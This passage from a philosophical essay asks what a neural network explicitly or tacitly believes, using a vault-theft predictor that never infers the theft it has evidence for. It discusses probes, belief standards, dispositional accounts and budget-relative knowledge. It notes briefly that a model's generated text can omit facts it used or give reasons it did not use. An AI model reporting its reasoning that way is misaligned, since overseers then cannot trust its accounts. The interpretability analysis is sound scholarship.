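But the model places no limit on how often the agent applies a rule. A predictor with rule 2 would believe that a diamond in a bag in a van in a ferry was in the ferry, and so on through a million containers. The model also doesn't distinguish a predictor that has applied the four rules from one that could apply them but hasn't. Under the definition at the start of this section, only the predictor that has derived the theft believes in it explicitly. One remedy is to count only the base facts and the results of derivations already carried out as explicit beliefs, so that the agent's explicit beliefs grow as it reasons. The vault predictor then explicitly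 believes the six facts and none of the four conclusions, whichever rules it has.

### What could be explicit in a network

For a program that stores sentences, one can find its explicit beliefs by reading the database. A neural network has no such database.

Kaplan and Schubert (2000) define belief in a way that could in principle apply to such a system. They model a believer as a machine with two functions. ASK takes the machine's current state and a sentence, and returns yes or no. TELL takes a state and a new sentence, and returns the next state. An agent in state $S$ believes $p$ if ASK$(S, p)$ returns yes, and $S$ doesn't have to be a list of sentences. But the vault predictor has no ASK function, so somebody would have to build one. If that function carried out the four steps before answering, the predictor would count as believing in the theft because of computation done by the function.

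Looking for something in the network itself seems more promising. An explicit belief might be a fact that a simple function can extract from the activations, a fact that a later computation uses, or a fact stated in the text the model generates. These three definitions give different results for the vault example.

Suppose a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a fact from a network's activations, can easily read off F3, the fact that someone put a glass copy in the case. The case-camera forecast of a slightly duller stone also uses F3. If the predictor then writes a summary of the night in the style of the guards, who noticed nothing, the summary would report a stone in the case and no releases, but would not mention the glass copy. F3 is therefore explicit if it only has to be readable by a probe or used in a forecast, but not if it has to appear in the text.

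Reading and use disagree about the theft. Suppose five activations $a_1, a_2, a_4, a_5, a_6$ correspond to the five premises, and each is 1 if its premise holds and 0 if it doesn't. Then all five premises hold exactly when

$$a_1 + a_2 + a_4 + a_5 + a_6 > 4.5.$$

A probe that adds five numbers and compares the total with a threshold is about as simple as a probe can be, and it would detect this theft every time. The reading criterion therefore implies that the predictor explicitly believes someone has stolen the diamond, even though no activation represents the theft and the probe combined the premises. The use criterion implies that it doesn't, because no later computation takes the theft as an input. Limiting probes to simple functions isn't enough to exclude unperformed inferences, at least when the inference only requires checking that several facts all hold.

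Use fits the definition of explicit belief best because it requires the fact to be available to the system, not merely to an observer. One can also test for use fairly directly by altering the activations that carry F3 so that they indicate the real diamond, letting the forward pass continue, and checking whether the forecast stone becomes brighter. This test doesn't fully settle what the activations are about, because a forecast of a dull stone might depend on "glass" or merely on "dull".

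Text is the least reliable of the three candidates, since a model can leave out facts it used or give reasons it didn't use. In extended reasoning, however, later computation can use a stated result, as He and colleagues' small transformers did with running products.

### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think no single test of this kind is enough. They set four conditions for an internal representation of truth in a language model, meaning a pattern that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to generate text. A representation can satisfy each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

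*Accuracy* requires that what one reads off the representation is mostly right on subjects where the model ought to have true beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein had found earlier that accuracy alone is a poor guide. Probes that other researchers had trained to detect true sentences scored over 80% on common facts when the data contained no negations, but only 40% to 60% once sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" were added.

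*Coherence* requires the readings to be consistent with each other, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and cover logical combinations of sentences. *Uniformity* requires one representation, read in one way, to work across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. *Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Researchers can test this by switching the representation from "true" to "false" and checking whether the model's answers get worse.

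Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these conditions for models that process sentences, but one can adapt them to the five-number probe. The probe is accurate about thefts like this one, and its answer always agrees with the five premises. It is not at all uniform, because it would miss a theft by drone, and it fails the condition of use completely. The glass copy is a much better candidate for a belief because its representation does affect a forecast.

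Coherence bears most directly on unperformed inferences, and how much it requires depends on the kind of belief. If beliefs are yes or no, consistency requires very little. A predictor that believes the six facts can consistently have no belief about theft, and would contradict itself only if it also believed that nobody had stolen the diamond.

Covering logical combinations is more demanding. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and in "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". In the letters used above, $o$ is part of F5, so a method that covers every combination of the letters must return a value for $o$ and for $o \wedge n$, the theft. If the method measures degrees of belief, the values should also obey the laws of probability, which require confidence in the theft once the predictor is sure enough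 of the premises. A perfectly coherent representation would therefore be logically omniscient about everything it covers.

Herrmann and Levinstein don't expect perfect coherence from language models, any more than from people. They hold that a representation is more like a belief the more coherent it is. Strangely, an unperformed inference then makes the whole representation less like a belief, including its readings about the bag and the van, without settling whether the predictor believes that a theft has taken place.

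Herrmann and Levinstein report that, in experiments by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, probes for truth worked better at later layers when the sentences were logically more complex. They suggest that a model given "A and B" might first evaluate A, then B, and then the whole. If so, the model reaches a coherent judgment by performing the inference, and it needs layers to do so. But the models in these experiments receive the sentence as input, whereas the vault predictor never receives the sentence "someone has stolen the diamond". If it did, and a probe then classified the sentence as true, the predictor might have formed the belief only because it was given the sentence.

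## Dispositional belief and dispositions to believe

People can form a belief because someone asks them a question. Most people agree at once that zebras in the wild don't wear overcoats, though few have ever thought about it. Perhaps they believed it all along, or perhaps they formed the belief when asked.

In a 1994 article in *Noûs*, the philosopher Robert Audi distinguished *dispositional beliefs* from *dispositions to believe*. A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds but isn't using at the moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who believes plaid ties are hideous even when he isn't thinking about ties. When the thought does come to mind, the belief is *occurrent*. A disposition to believe is a readiness to form a belief that one doesn't yet hold.

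*Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) illustrates a disposition to believe with arithmetic. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this rule can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But unless they spend a lot of time thinking about such things, they don't seem to believe that 112 isn't divisible by 3 until they do the calculation.

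Harry and the person who knows the rule would both answer promptly, so their answers don't show which of them already had the belief. Audi described a disposition by what triggers it and what then happens. A fragile glass, for example, breaks when struck. A question about ties makes Harry recall a belief, while a question about 112 makes the other person form one. Harry's belief also affects him when nobody asks, for example when he walks past the plaid ties in a shop. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing something typically involves a disposition to treat it as true in any reasoning where it is relevant. Someone who knows the rule but hasn't applied it to 112 might buy 112 sweets to share equally among three children.

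Audi thought that many supposed *tacit beliefs*, which a person is said to hold without having stored them separately, are only dispositions to believe. To explain how someone can quickly answer that zebras don't wear overcoats, we need only some stored beliefs about animals and clothes and an ability to reason from them. The person need not have had a belief about zebras and overcoats before the question.

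### A stored core and what follows quickly

The opposing view starts from *representationalism*, the idea that believing something requires a representation with that content in the mind, ready for use in reasoning and action. Suppose Cynthia has stored the fact that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her fridge door. She also seems to believe that the fridge contains fewer than 100 bottles of beer, fewer than 101, and so on without end. Even without this endless series, Schwitzgebel suggests, she plausibly has a billion closely related beliefs about the beer, because they can vary in nine respects, such as location, price and brand, with ten options for each. Storing even 1% of them separately would require ten million representations.

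Representationalists replied that Cynthia stores a few *core* beliefs and holds the rest tacitly. Daniel Dennett discussed the idea that people tacitly believe whatever they can swiftly derive from what they have stored. Tacit belief in this sense covers much less than implicit belief, which includes consequences that nobody could derive in a lifetime. But swiftness is a matter of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, citing Hartry Field and William Lycan, so no sharp line separates what people tacitly believe from what merely follows from their beliefs.

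The account gives sensible results for whether zebras wear overcoats, which people can work out almost instantly, and for a theorem whose proof takes an hour, which they don't believe until they have the proof. A sum such as 245 + 382 = 627 is harder to classify. An accountant might need a second to work it out and a child thirty. If a second is fast enough, the account implies that the accountant has believed for years that 245 + 382 = 627 without ever having added those two numbers.

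Schwitzgebel's example of 112 is a problem for the same reason. The person can derive the result swiftly but seems only disposed to believe it, so the account treats some cases that Audi wanted to exclude as tacit beliefs. The account also fails for anyone whose stored beliefs conflict. In ordinary logic, every statement can be derived from a contradiction in a couple of short steps, so such a person would tacitly believe everything.

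Schwitzgebel also objects that nobody could find out which of Cynthia's beliefs are core. She might store "there's beer in the fridge" and derive "there's Lucky Lager in the fridge", do the reverse, or store both or neither. Differences in how fast she answers might only reflect how long she takes to process the words. This objection is weaker for neural networks, because researchers can read and alter a network's internal states.

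Mark Crimmins proposed in 1992 that a person has a *virtual belief* if, roughly, they are disposed to think and act as if they had stored it. Most people pass this test for the zebra example but fail it for the hour-long proof. Most also fail it for the sum, because someone who had stored the answer would notice a wrong total on a bill without adding it up. It is unclear how close the match must be. People usually recall a stored answer a little faster than they derive one, and if that difference counted, they would have hardly any virtual beliefs.

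### Believing as a pattern of dispositions

Derivation from stored beliefs can't account for every belief-like pattern of behaviour. Dennett discussed a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early because of how its many strategies combine. Its programmers wrote no instruction to do this, and one can't swiftly derive it from the instructions they did write. Few people would say that the program literally believes it should get its queen out early, but a human mind might produce a similar pattern in a similar way. If the pattern is enough for belief in the human case, it is unclear why any other belief should require a stored representation.

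*Dispositionalists* conclude that it doesn't. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002), Schwitzgebel argued that to believe something is to have enough of the dispositions that people associate with believing it. These include dispositions to behave in certain ways, draw certain conclusions, and have certain feelings, such as surprise on finding out one was wrong.

On this account, most people believe that zebras don't wear overcoats. They would say so, they would be startled to see a zebra in a coat, and they would assume that a coat they found on the savannah belonged to a person. They don't believe the answer to the sum before working it out, because their only relevant disposition is to give the right answer after a short calculation. Someone who hasn't found the hour-long proof would say "I don't know" and be no more surprised by a refutation than by a proof.

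The account also allows for cases in between. Someone who added 245 and 382 last week might hesitate over the answer now but feel that 672 looks wrong. Schwitzgebel thinks that it is not quite right to say either that this person believes the sum is 627 or that they lack the belief, and that there is no further fact to discover. Moore (2023) rejects the account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*.

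### Questions that create beliefs

Any account that relies on people's readiness to say yes has to deal with the possibility that the question produced the belief. The philosopher C. B. Martin raised the same problem for dispositions in general by describing a device that, when attached to a dead wire, makes the wire live as soon as anything touches it. Current would flow if you touched the wire, but the wire isn't live until you do. Similarly, someone who would say yes if you asked may have no belief on the matter until you ask. A talkative dinner guest, for example, might argue with conviction that the town needs a second bridge, having never considered it before.

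Schwitzgebel's account reduces this problem by counting many dispositions besides the disposition to answer, but the problem remains because events other than questions can also prompt new thoughts. A tourist who is surprised to see a zebra in an overcoat might form, at that moment, the belief that zebras don't wear overcoats.

Researchers have a better way to check whether a question created the answer when they study a language model. In most such models, the computation for each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so a question placed after a story can't change the activations computed while processing the story. If those activations already represent the answer and the model goes on to use it, the question didn't create it. The question probably prompted the inference if the answer first appears in the activations for the question. The check fails if the probe computes the answer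 itself, as the five-number probe for the theft did, instead of reading it from the activations.

A belief can also be present when the expected response is missing. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it won't break when dropped. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a person in Moscow in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet. Dispositionalists usually reply that dispositions show themselves only when other things are equal, and many also count private responses, such as silent disapproval, as manifestations of belief. Schiller, in *Phenomenal Dispositions*, argues that this isn't enough for accounts that treat belief as a disposition to make a conscious judgment, because a person can believe something without being disposed to judge it true.

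Training can block a language model's answers in a comparable way. A model that has learned to refuse questions about explosives may still use what it has stored about them when it corrects a chemistry essay, so its refusal is poor evidence that it lacks the belief. If a model refuses the same questions and can't use the information in any other task either, training seems to have removed the belief rather than blocked its expression.

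### What counts as a response from a network

A researcher who wants to know a model's dispositions has to decide which responses count. The model might answer a question directly, in the forward pass that follows it, or only after extended reasoning, or only after further training. These cases don't exactly match Audi's distinction. A direct answer may come from a stored fact, but a forward pass can also contain some inference. An answer that comes only after reasoning usually suggests a disposition to believe, although people and models sometimes need time to retrieve something they have stored.

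Further training is the most ambiguous case. If a few examples of polite, complete answers make a model stop refusing, the training probably unblocked something the model already had. If researchers train the vault predictor on a thousand other thefts and it then reports this one, they may have taught it the four steps. In that case, the model previously had only a disposition to acquire a disposition to believe, which hardly counts as belief, because almost any large network could learn to answer almost any question given enough examples.

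*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes, as a rough rule, that a neural network's activations encode occurrent attitudes, such as a judgment the system is now making, and its weights encode dispositional ones, such as the standing belief that Paris is the capital of France. This fits the argument in *Occurrent states* (Bartlett, 2018) that a state is occurrent when it is active, whether or not it is conscious. The predictor's representation of the glass copy is occurrent in this sense because the case-camera forecast uses it.

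A network's weights both store facts and determine how it derives new ones. The same weights may let a model recall that Paris is the capital of France and work out that 245 + 382 = 627, although only the first is a belief it already held. Pointing to the weights therefore doesn't distinguish dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe. That requires finding out whether the model retrieves the answer or computes it, for example by altering one stored fact and seeing which other answers change. In an experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then also advised people to fly to Rome to see it.

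The rule does imply that the predictor's weights can't contain a stored belief that someone stole the diamond, because training fixed them before the night of the theft. At most, the weights could give the predictor a way to infer the theft from its activations. Activations can hold dispositional beliefs as well as occurrent ones, at least if the network keeps some of them for later. At 05:00, for example, the predictor might still hold the fact that the diamond was in the case at 02:09 without using it for any current forecast.

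Chalmers wants researchers to build a *thought logger*, a system that takes the computational facts about an AI system and lists its beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. He notes that the list might be infinite, since a system that believes $p$ arguably has a dispositional belief in "$p$ or $q$" for every $q$. He suggests that the log could include only occurrent attitudes, only the most significant ones, or only those that meet some search criterion.

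In the vault example, a log of occurrent attitudes would include the six facts and leave out the theft. A log of the most significant attitudes would also leave out the theft, however much it matters to the owner, unless the predictor actually had that attitude. A search for everything the predictor is disposed to conclude might find it, but such a search can be impossible to complete. Whether a system would ever reach a conclusion can depend on whether some computation stops, and no algorithm can determine that in every case. Chalmers mentions this as a possible limit on thought logging if a system's attitudes sometimes depend on such facts.

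### Measuring a model's belief by its answers

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a language model's degree of belief by one disposition, its tendency to say yes. Give the model the question "Is it the case that $p$?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, such as "yes" and "indeed". Call this total $as(p)$, and let $ds(p)$ be the corresponding total for disagreement. The model's *credence*, or degree of belief, is

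$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}.$$

The division removes evasive replies. Suppose a model agrees with probability 0.45, disagrees with probability 0.15, and otherwise replies that it can't discuss such matters. Its credence in $p$ is then 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues call what this measures *revealed belief*, and they note that the method doesn't work for models that can lie.

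The formula gives a credence for any proposition one can phrase as a question, as long as the model assigns some probability to agreeing or disagreeing. This generality is useful, but it means the formula can't distinguish a stored belief from a new one. A model might have the same credence of 0.98 that Paris is in France, that zebras don't wear overcoats, and that 3 doesn't divide 112. It would also have a credence in a theorem whose proof takes an hour, perhaps 0.5 if it had no idea whether the theorem was true. Since the model processes the question before answering, the credence describes the model after any inference the question prompted.

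Hofweber and colleagues think belief requires more than a credence of this kind. Beliefs are supposed to be true, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to continue text are supposed to help it predict text. If a false picture of the world predicts the text better, nothing in its training favors the true one. They argue that models trained only on ordinary text generally lack beliefs, but that a model may gain them from training that rewards truthfulness, from training on text chosen for its truth, or from a suitable connection to the world through a camera.

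The vault predictor is hard to classify because it has cameras, but training rewards it for forecasting what they will show, even when one has been doctored. Hofweber and colleagues raise the worry that a camera might connect a model only to how things appear. If so, even the predictor's states about the glass copy wouldn't be beliefs in their sense, although those states would still represent the world and affect the forecasts.

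For models that do aim at truth, Hofweber and colleagues argue that credences ought to obey the laws of probability. They rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. One can score credences by squaring their distances from the truth, which is 1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one, and adding up the results, so that lower totals are better. Suppose a model has credence 0.6 in $p$ and also 0.6 in "not $p$". Whichever is true, its score is

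$$(1 - 0.6)^2 + (0 - 0.6)^2 = 0.52.$$

Credences of 0.5 in each would score 0.50 whichever is true, so the model could improve its score without learning anything about $p$. Joyce proved that any credences that break the laws of probability can be improved on in this way.

A truth-seeking model that was nearly certain of all five premises ought therefore to be confident of the theft. It could lack that confidence and still have credences, just as people can have inconsistent beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave coherence out of their definition of credence, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein hold that the less coherent a representation is, the less it is like a belief. Separating what a model believes from what it ought to believe makes an unperformed inference easier to describe. One can say that the model believes the premises, doesn't believe the conclusion, and would be more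 rational if it did.

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) instead includes a definition under which a model knows $p$ only if $p$ is true, the model is confident of $p$ and of everything that follows from $p$, and nothing it believes contradicts $p$. This definition is extremely demanding. "Van 7 left the site or the moon is made of cheese" follows from the fact that van 7 left, so a model with no confidence in that sentence wouldn't know that the van had left. No single premise entails the theft, but all five together do. A predictor that failed to infer the theft would therefore not know the five premises taken together, even if they were all true and it was sure of them.

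Fierro and colleagues also offer a looser, more practical definition, which considers only relevant consequences and requires only that the model probably knows them. Whether the diamond is gone is clearly relevant to the owner but not to the predictor's forecasts. The looser definition therefore leaves open whether the predictor has to believe the diamond was stolen in order to know the facts that imply it.

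### What each account implies about the theft

Philosophers also disagree about whether a system like the predictor can have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that all viable theories that define belief by dispositions to behave imply that language agents (programs that use a language model to plan and act) have beliefs. Many also imply that simpler systems without language have beliefs. Schwitzgebel's account requires feelings as well, so a system without conscious experience could be at most a borderline believer. Friedl and colleagues avoid the dispute because their causal models don't require a choice between representationalism and dispositionalism. That works for many purposes, but the theories can have different implications about the theft even if one grants that the predictor believes the six facts.

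Audi's distinction implies that the predictor doesn't believe anyone has stolen the diamond, since it has never formed that belief. Whether it is *disposed* to believe it depends on what would happen if something prompted it, which the story leaves open. The owner can't question the predictor in words, but could give it a new sequence of actions in which a guard unties the grey bag in front of the gate camera at 02:25. If the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond, it has probably combined the facts about the case and the bag. This would be good evidence that it was disposed to infer where the diamond was. It wouldn't show that the predictor had already made that inference on the original sequence, where nobody opened the bag and the forecast didn't depend on its contents.

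If tacit belief means being able to derive something quickly, the answer depends on who or what is deriving it. A person who heard the six facts would infer the theft in seconds. The predictor might lack the necessary rules, and then it couldn't derive the theft at all. Even with the rules, it would first have to find the right premises. If it had computed a million facts about the night, there would be about $8 \times 10^{27}$ ways to choose five of them. A question about the diamond would greatly narrow the search, which could start with the facts about the diamond and follow it from the case to the bag to the van. The question would then have helped produce the answer, even though it contained no information about the theft.

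Virtual belief gives the stranger result that the predictor, judged only by its actual forecasts, behaves just as if it believed that someone had stolen the diamond and also just as if it believed that nobody had. A predictor that had stored the theft would make the same forecasts for this night, because none of them depends on whether there was a theft. Only the predictor's forecasts for other sequences, such as the one in which a guard opens the bag, could distinguish the two beliefs.

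The verdict on Schwitzgebel's account also depends on those other forecasts. If the predictor consistently forecast a diamond when someone opened the bag, an empty case when someone removed the copy, and an alarm when a guard tested the stone, it would have part of the pattern of dispositions that goes with believing that the diamond was stolen, and it might be an in-between case. But those dispositions would mainly concern where the diamond is. Forecasts of opened bags don't show whether the predictor has connected the missing diamond with the missing authorisation, which is the last of the four steps and the one that makes the removal a theft.

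## Knowledge relative to a computing budget

The number 1591 is the product of two primes, 37 and 43. Anyone who has the number has all the information needed to find these factors. Many people can check in their heads that 37 × 43 = 1591, since (40 − 3)(40 + 3) = 1600 − 9, but far fewer could find the factors without a hint. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them from the product in a reasonable time.

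Implicit belief does not capture this difference, because a number's factors follow from it however hard they are to find. An inference budget accounts for the difference by defining what a system knows relative to a procedure and a limit on how much work the procedure may do.

### An algorithm that answers yes

Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), gave each agent an algorithm $A$ for working out what it knows. The algorithm takes a sentence $p$ and the agent's data $\ell$, and returns "yes", "no" or "?". "No" means that the agent doesn't know $p$, which is different from $p$ being false, and "?" means that the algorithm couldn't work it out. Then

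$$\text{the agent algorithmically knows } p \iff A(p, \ell) = \text{“yes”}.$$

When the question is whether a large number is prime, either the rule "always say yes" or the rule "always say no" gives the right answer, so the existence of a correct algorithm isn't enough for knowledge. Halpern and colleagues therefore made the algorithm the agent actually uses part of its current state. They called an algorithm *sound* if it answers "yes" only when the agent knows $p$ in the possible-worlds sense, and "no" only when the agent doesn't. Without soundness, the definition describes something closer to belief, because a faulty algorithm can answer "yes" when $p$ is false.

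In their example, two people receive the same encrypted message, but only one has the key. In the possible-worlds sense, both know what the message says. Only the person with the key has a fast way to decrypt it, so only that person algorithmically knows its content. One can treat the key either as data or as part of the algorithm, and the same is true of a neural network's weights.

Halpern and colleagues assumed that the algorithm finishes within one round of the system's activity, and they left the length of a round to whoever builds the model. Making the limit explicit gives a definition of *budget-relative knowledge*. For a sound procedure $A$ and a budget of $n$ steps,

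$$K_{A,n}\,p \iff A(p, \ell) \text{ returns “yes” within } n \text{ steps}.$$

A larger budget never takes knowledge away. With a budget of zero, the system knows only what it already holds in a form that $A$ can return at once. With an unlimited budget and a procedure that eventually finds every valid inference, it is logically omniscient again. As Halpern and colleagues pointed out, algorithmic knowledge has no interesting general properties if the algorithm can be anything, so we learn little from the definition until we specify $A$.

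### Counting steps

The logician Ho Ngoc Duc thought it was a mistake to avoid logical omniscience by giving agents a weaker logic, since even a weak logic demands too much of some agents and describes competent ones badly. In *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents* (1997), he argued that someone who knows the premises of a valid rule will know the conclusion if she performs the inference. His 1997 logic had an operator for what an agent knows "after some course of thought", but didn't specify how long the thought takes. In his thesis, *Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge* (2001), he added time limits, so that a formula can state that an agent knows $p$ within $n$ units of time.

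In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper worked out how such numbers combine. Suppose an agent can come to believe $p$ in one step and "if $p$ then $q$" in two. Applying modus ponens takes one more step, so the agent can come to believe $q$ in four. This blocks the earlier argument that an agent who makes every easy inference must reach every conclusion, because each inference uses some of the agent's limited number of steps.

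Bjerring and Skipper count only the steps in a successful chain of reasoning, not the failed attempts before it. A predictor with a million facts could start by trying to join any of about $5 \times 10^{11}$ pairs. A four-step chain to the theft exists even if the predictor would try useless pairs for years before finding it. Duc's thesis was meant to be stricter, because it required the agent to choose a suitable method and finish on time. In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, Artemov and Kuznets (2014) objected that Duc left the details unspecified, and that knowledge in $n$ steps still partly describes what the agent could know with the right strategy.

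They proposed two tests of their own for a logic of knowledge as a whole. A logic passes the weak test if, whenever it proves a claim of the form "the agent knows $F$", $F$ has a proof whose length is at most some polynomial in the length of the claim. A polynomial, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, grows much more slowly than an exponential such as $2^n$. A logic passes the strong test if a polynomial-time algorithm can construct such a proof from the claim.

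Artemov and Kuznets compare the proof with the whole knowledge claim, not just with $F$, because the claim can include a justification. Stating Fermat's Last Theorem does not help anyone know that it is true, but the long expression that the proof-checking program Coq produced for the four colour theorem contains enough information for another computer to reconstruct and check the proof. In the standard logic of knowledge, the claim that an agent knows $F$ is only one symbol longer than $F$ and includes no justification. Artemov and Kuznets proved that such a logic fails even the weak test, unless every truth of propositional logic has a short proof, which most researchers doubt.

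These tests can't settle whether the vault predictor knows a particular fact, but they suggest that anyone who says it does can reasonably be expected to supply the derivation. For the theft, the derivation consists of the five premises and four steps, which a person could check in under a minute.

### Feasible derivations

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) uses prime numbers to link knowledge to feasible computation. The largest known prime at the time was $2^{43112609} - 1$. Nobody would say that "the first prime larger than $2^{43112609} - 1$" was also known, even though that expression picks out exactly one number and a program could eventually print its digits. Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast algorithm for writing out the digits of $2^k - 1$ for any $k$, but had no comparably fast algorithm guaranteed to find the next prime.

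Aaronson treated the factors of 1591, an example from Stalnaker, in the same way. "Is 1591 equal to 43 × 37?" belongs to an infinite family of multiplication questions, and "What are the prime factors of 1591?" to an infinite family of factoring questions. A person can have a fast method for the first family and none for the second. He proposed that much of what we call knowledge is knowing how to answer a whole family of questions in a reasonable time.

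It is also less of a problem to assume that an agent can combine whatever it has when we are describing know-how rather than knowledge of facts. If an agent knows every fact that follows from its facts by easy steps, it knows all their consequences. In 1965 the computer scientist Alan Cobham listed some basic operations, including addition and multiplication, and some ways of building new operations from old ones. Applying them any number of times yields exactly the functions that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. An agent could therefore have all these methods, combine them freely, and still be unable to factor large numbers, if no polynomial-time method for factoring exists.

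This approach is of little help with a single case, because "polynomial" and "exponential" describe how the work grows as the questions get longer. On an $n \times n$ board, perfect chess provably takes exponential time. On the ordinary 8 × 8 board, it takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps $10^{60}$, and a fixed number counts as polynomial however large it is. The theory therefore can't explain why someone who knows the rules of ordinary chess doesn't know how to play perfectly. Aaronson replied that growth rates are usually a good guide to practical difficulty, but he accepted that complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience. The theory is even less help with the vault, where the inference would take a fixed number of steps, whether four or four million.

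A particular number can also become feasible to factor while the rate at which the work grows with a number's size stays the same. Researchers factored a 768-bit RSA challenge number, a test case for a common encryption method, in 2009 and an 829-bit one in 2020. Both efforts used the same basic method, but the second had faster hardware and better software. It still took about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is the work one processor core does in a year. Each number's factors had been fixed all along, and only the difficulty of finding them had changed. A claim that nobody can know the factors of some number therefore needs to specify a date, a method and a set of machines.

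### Information that an observer can use

Instead of counting steps, one can fix what an observer is able to compute and measure how well it predicts. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, took this approach. They started from Claude Shannon's theory of information, which measures how much learning $X$ reduces one's uncertainty about $Y$ but assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. They limited the observer to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction rules. Each rule $f$ takes an observation $x$, or nothing at all (written $\varnothing$), and gives a probability $f[x](y)$ to each possible answer $y$. The observer's uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any rule in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve, if a rule that gives the true answer probability $P$ incurs a penalty of $-\log_2 P$ bits:

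$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big].$$

The *usable information* is the amount by which observing $X$ lowers this uncertainty:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Suppose somebody picks one of four numbers at random, and the observer has to predict whether its smaller prime factor ends in 7.

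| Number | Factors | Smaller factor | Does it end in 7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1591 | 37 × 43 | 37 | Yes |
| 2491 | 47 × 53 | 47 | Yes |
| 1081 | 23 × 47 | 23 | No |
| 2021 | 43 × 47 | 43 | No |

The answer is "yes" half the time, so without an observation the uncertainty is $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit. An observer with unlimited computing power can factor the number and remove all the uncertainty, so by Shannon's measure the number contains 1 bit about the answer. Let $\mathcal{V}$ contain only rules that look at the last digit of what they receive. All four numbers end in 1, so the best such rule still gives each answer probability 0.5, and the usable information is zero. If someone factors the number and passes on the smaller factor, an observer limited to these rules sees a 7 or a 3 and is right every time. The usable information is now 1 bit, although the number already determined the factor.

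Under Shannon's theory, no such gain is possible, because no calculation on $X$ can increase the information that $X$ carries about something else. Xu and colleagues argued that this is the wrong rule for machine learning, and used decryption as their main example. A program that reads English gets almost nothing from an encrypted message but a great deal from the decrypted text. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity* makes the same point about neural networks, where a representation that encodes a fact in a convoluted way can contain a lot of information about it by Shannon's measure but very little that a given reader can use.

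Whether information about the theft is usable therefore depends on the reader as well as the predictor. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) emphasises this point for representations in general. If $\mathcal{V}$ includes the five-number probe described earlier, the predictor's activations contain all the usable information about thefts of this kind. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only rules that use one activation at a time, the activations generally contain less usable information. Neither result shows that the predictor itself has used the information.

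Usable information is also an average over many cases, while the owner wants to know about one night. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version for single cases, which compares how well the best rules predict a particular answer with and without the observation. This measure can be negative when the observation misleads the observer.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also makes information depend on the observer's computing power, but it separates what looks random to an observer from the structure the observer can learn. A pseudorandom number generator, for example, turns a short secret seed into a long string of digits. The seed determines every digit, but an observer with limited time and no access to the seed can't distinguish the string from noise. *Epiplexity*, the paper's measure of learnable structure, describes how much an observer can extract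 from a whole dataset, so it can't be used to determine whether a predictor knows about one theft. It does give a precise sense in which computation can create information, as when mathematicians derive new results from axioms they already had.

### Confidence before a proof

People often have good reason to expect a result they haven't derived, but standard probability theory can't represent this. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, note that if probabilities respect all of logic, the output of any computation that eventually stops must have probability 1 before anyone runs it.

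*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. One can picture it as a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The share's price is the algorithm's credence, so a price of 30 cents means a credence of 0.3. As a slower process proves statements one after another, traders look for patterns in the results.

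Suppose every program in a long series has printed an even number so far, but a share that pays $1 if the next one does too still costs 50 cents. A trader who buys one share each time gains 50 cents per program. Under the *logical induction criterion*, very roughly, no trader with a polynomial-time strategy and limited risk may make unlimited profits. The price must therefore rise towards $1, often long before anyone has the resources to run the later programs. If a sequence has no pattern that such traders can find, the prices settle at the frequency of each outcome. For a distant digit of π, the share for each of the ten possible digits should cost about 10 cents.

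A real predictor might likewise be fairly confident of a theft without taking the four steps, if it had learned that objects leaving in bags at night without an entry under "releases" have usually been stolen. The vault story excludes this, because no activation represents a theft. For a predictor that does work this way, one could record its credence at each budget instead of a yes or no. Logical induction wouldn't determine what that credence should be on a particular night. Its criterion restricts traders' profits over unlimited time, so it permits a badly wrong credence in any one statement on any one day.

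### The vault with zero to four steps

To apply budgets to the vault, we need a procedure as well as a number. The table compares three procedures that start from the same six facts. Each row lists what one more unit of budget adds.

| Budget | One join at a time | Several joins in each round | One rule with five premises |
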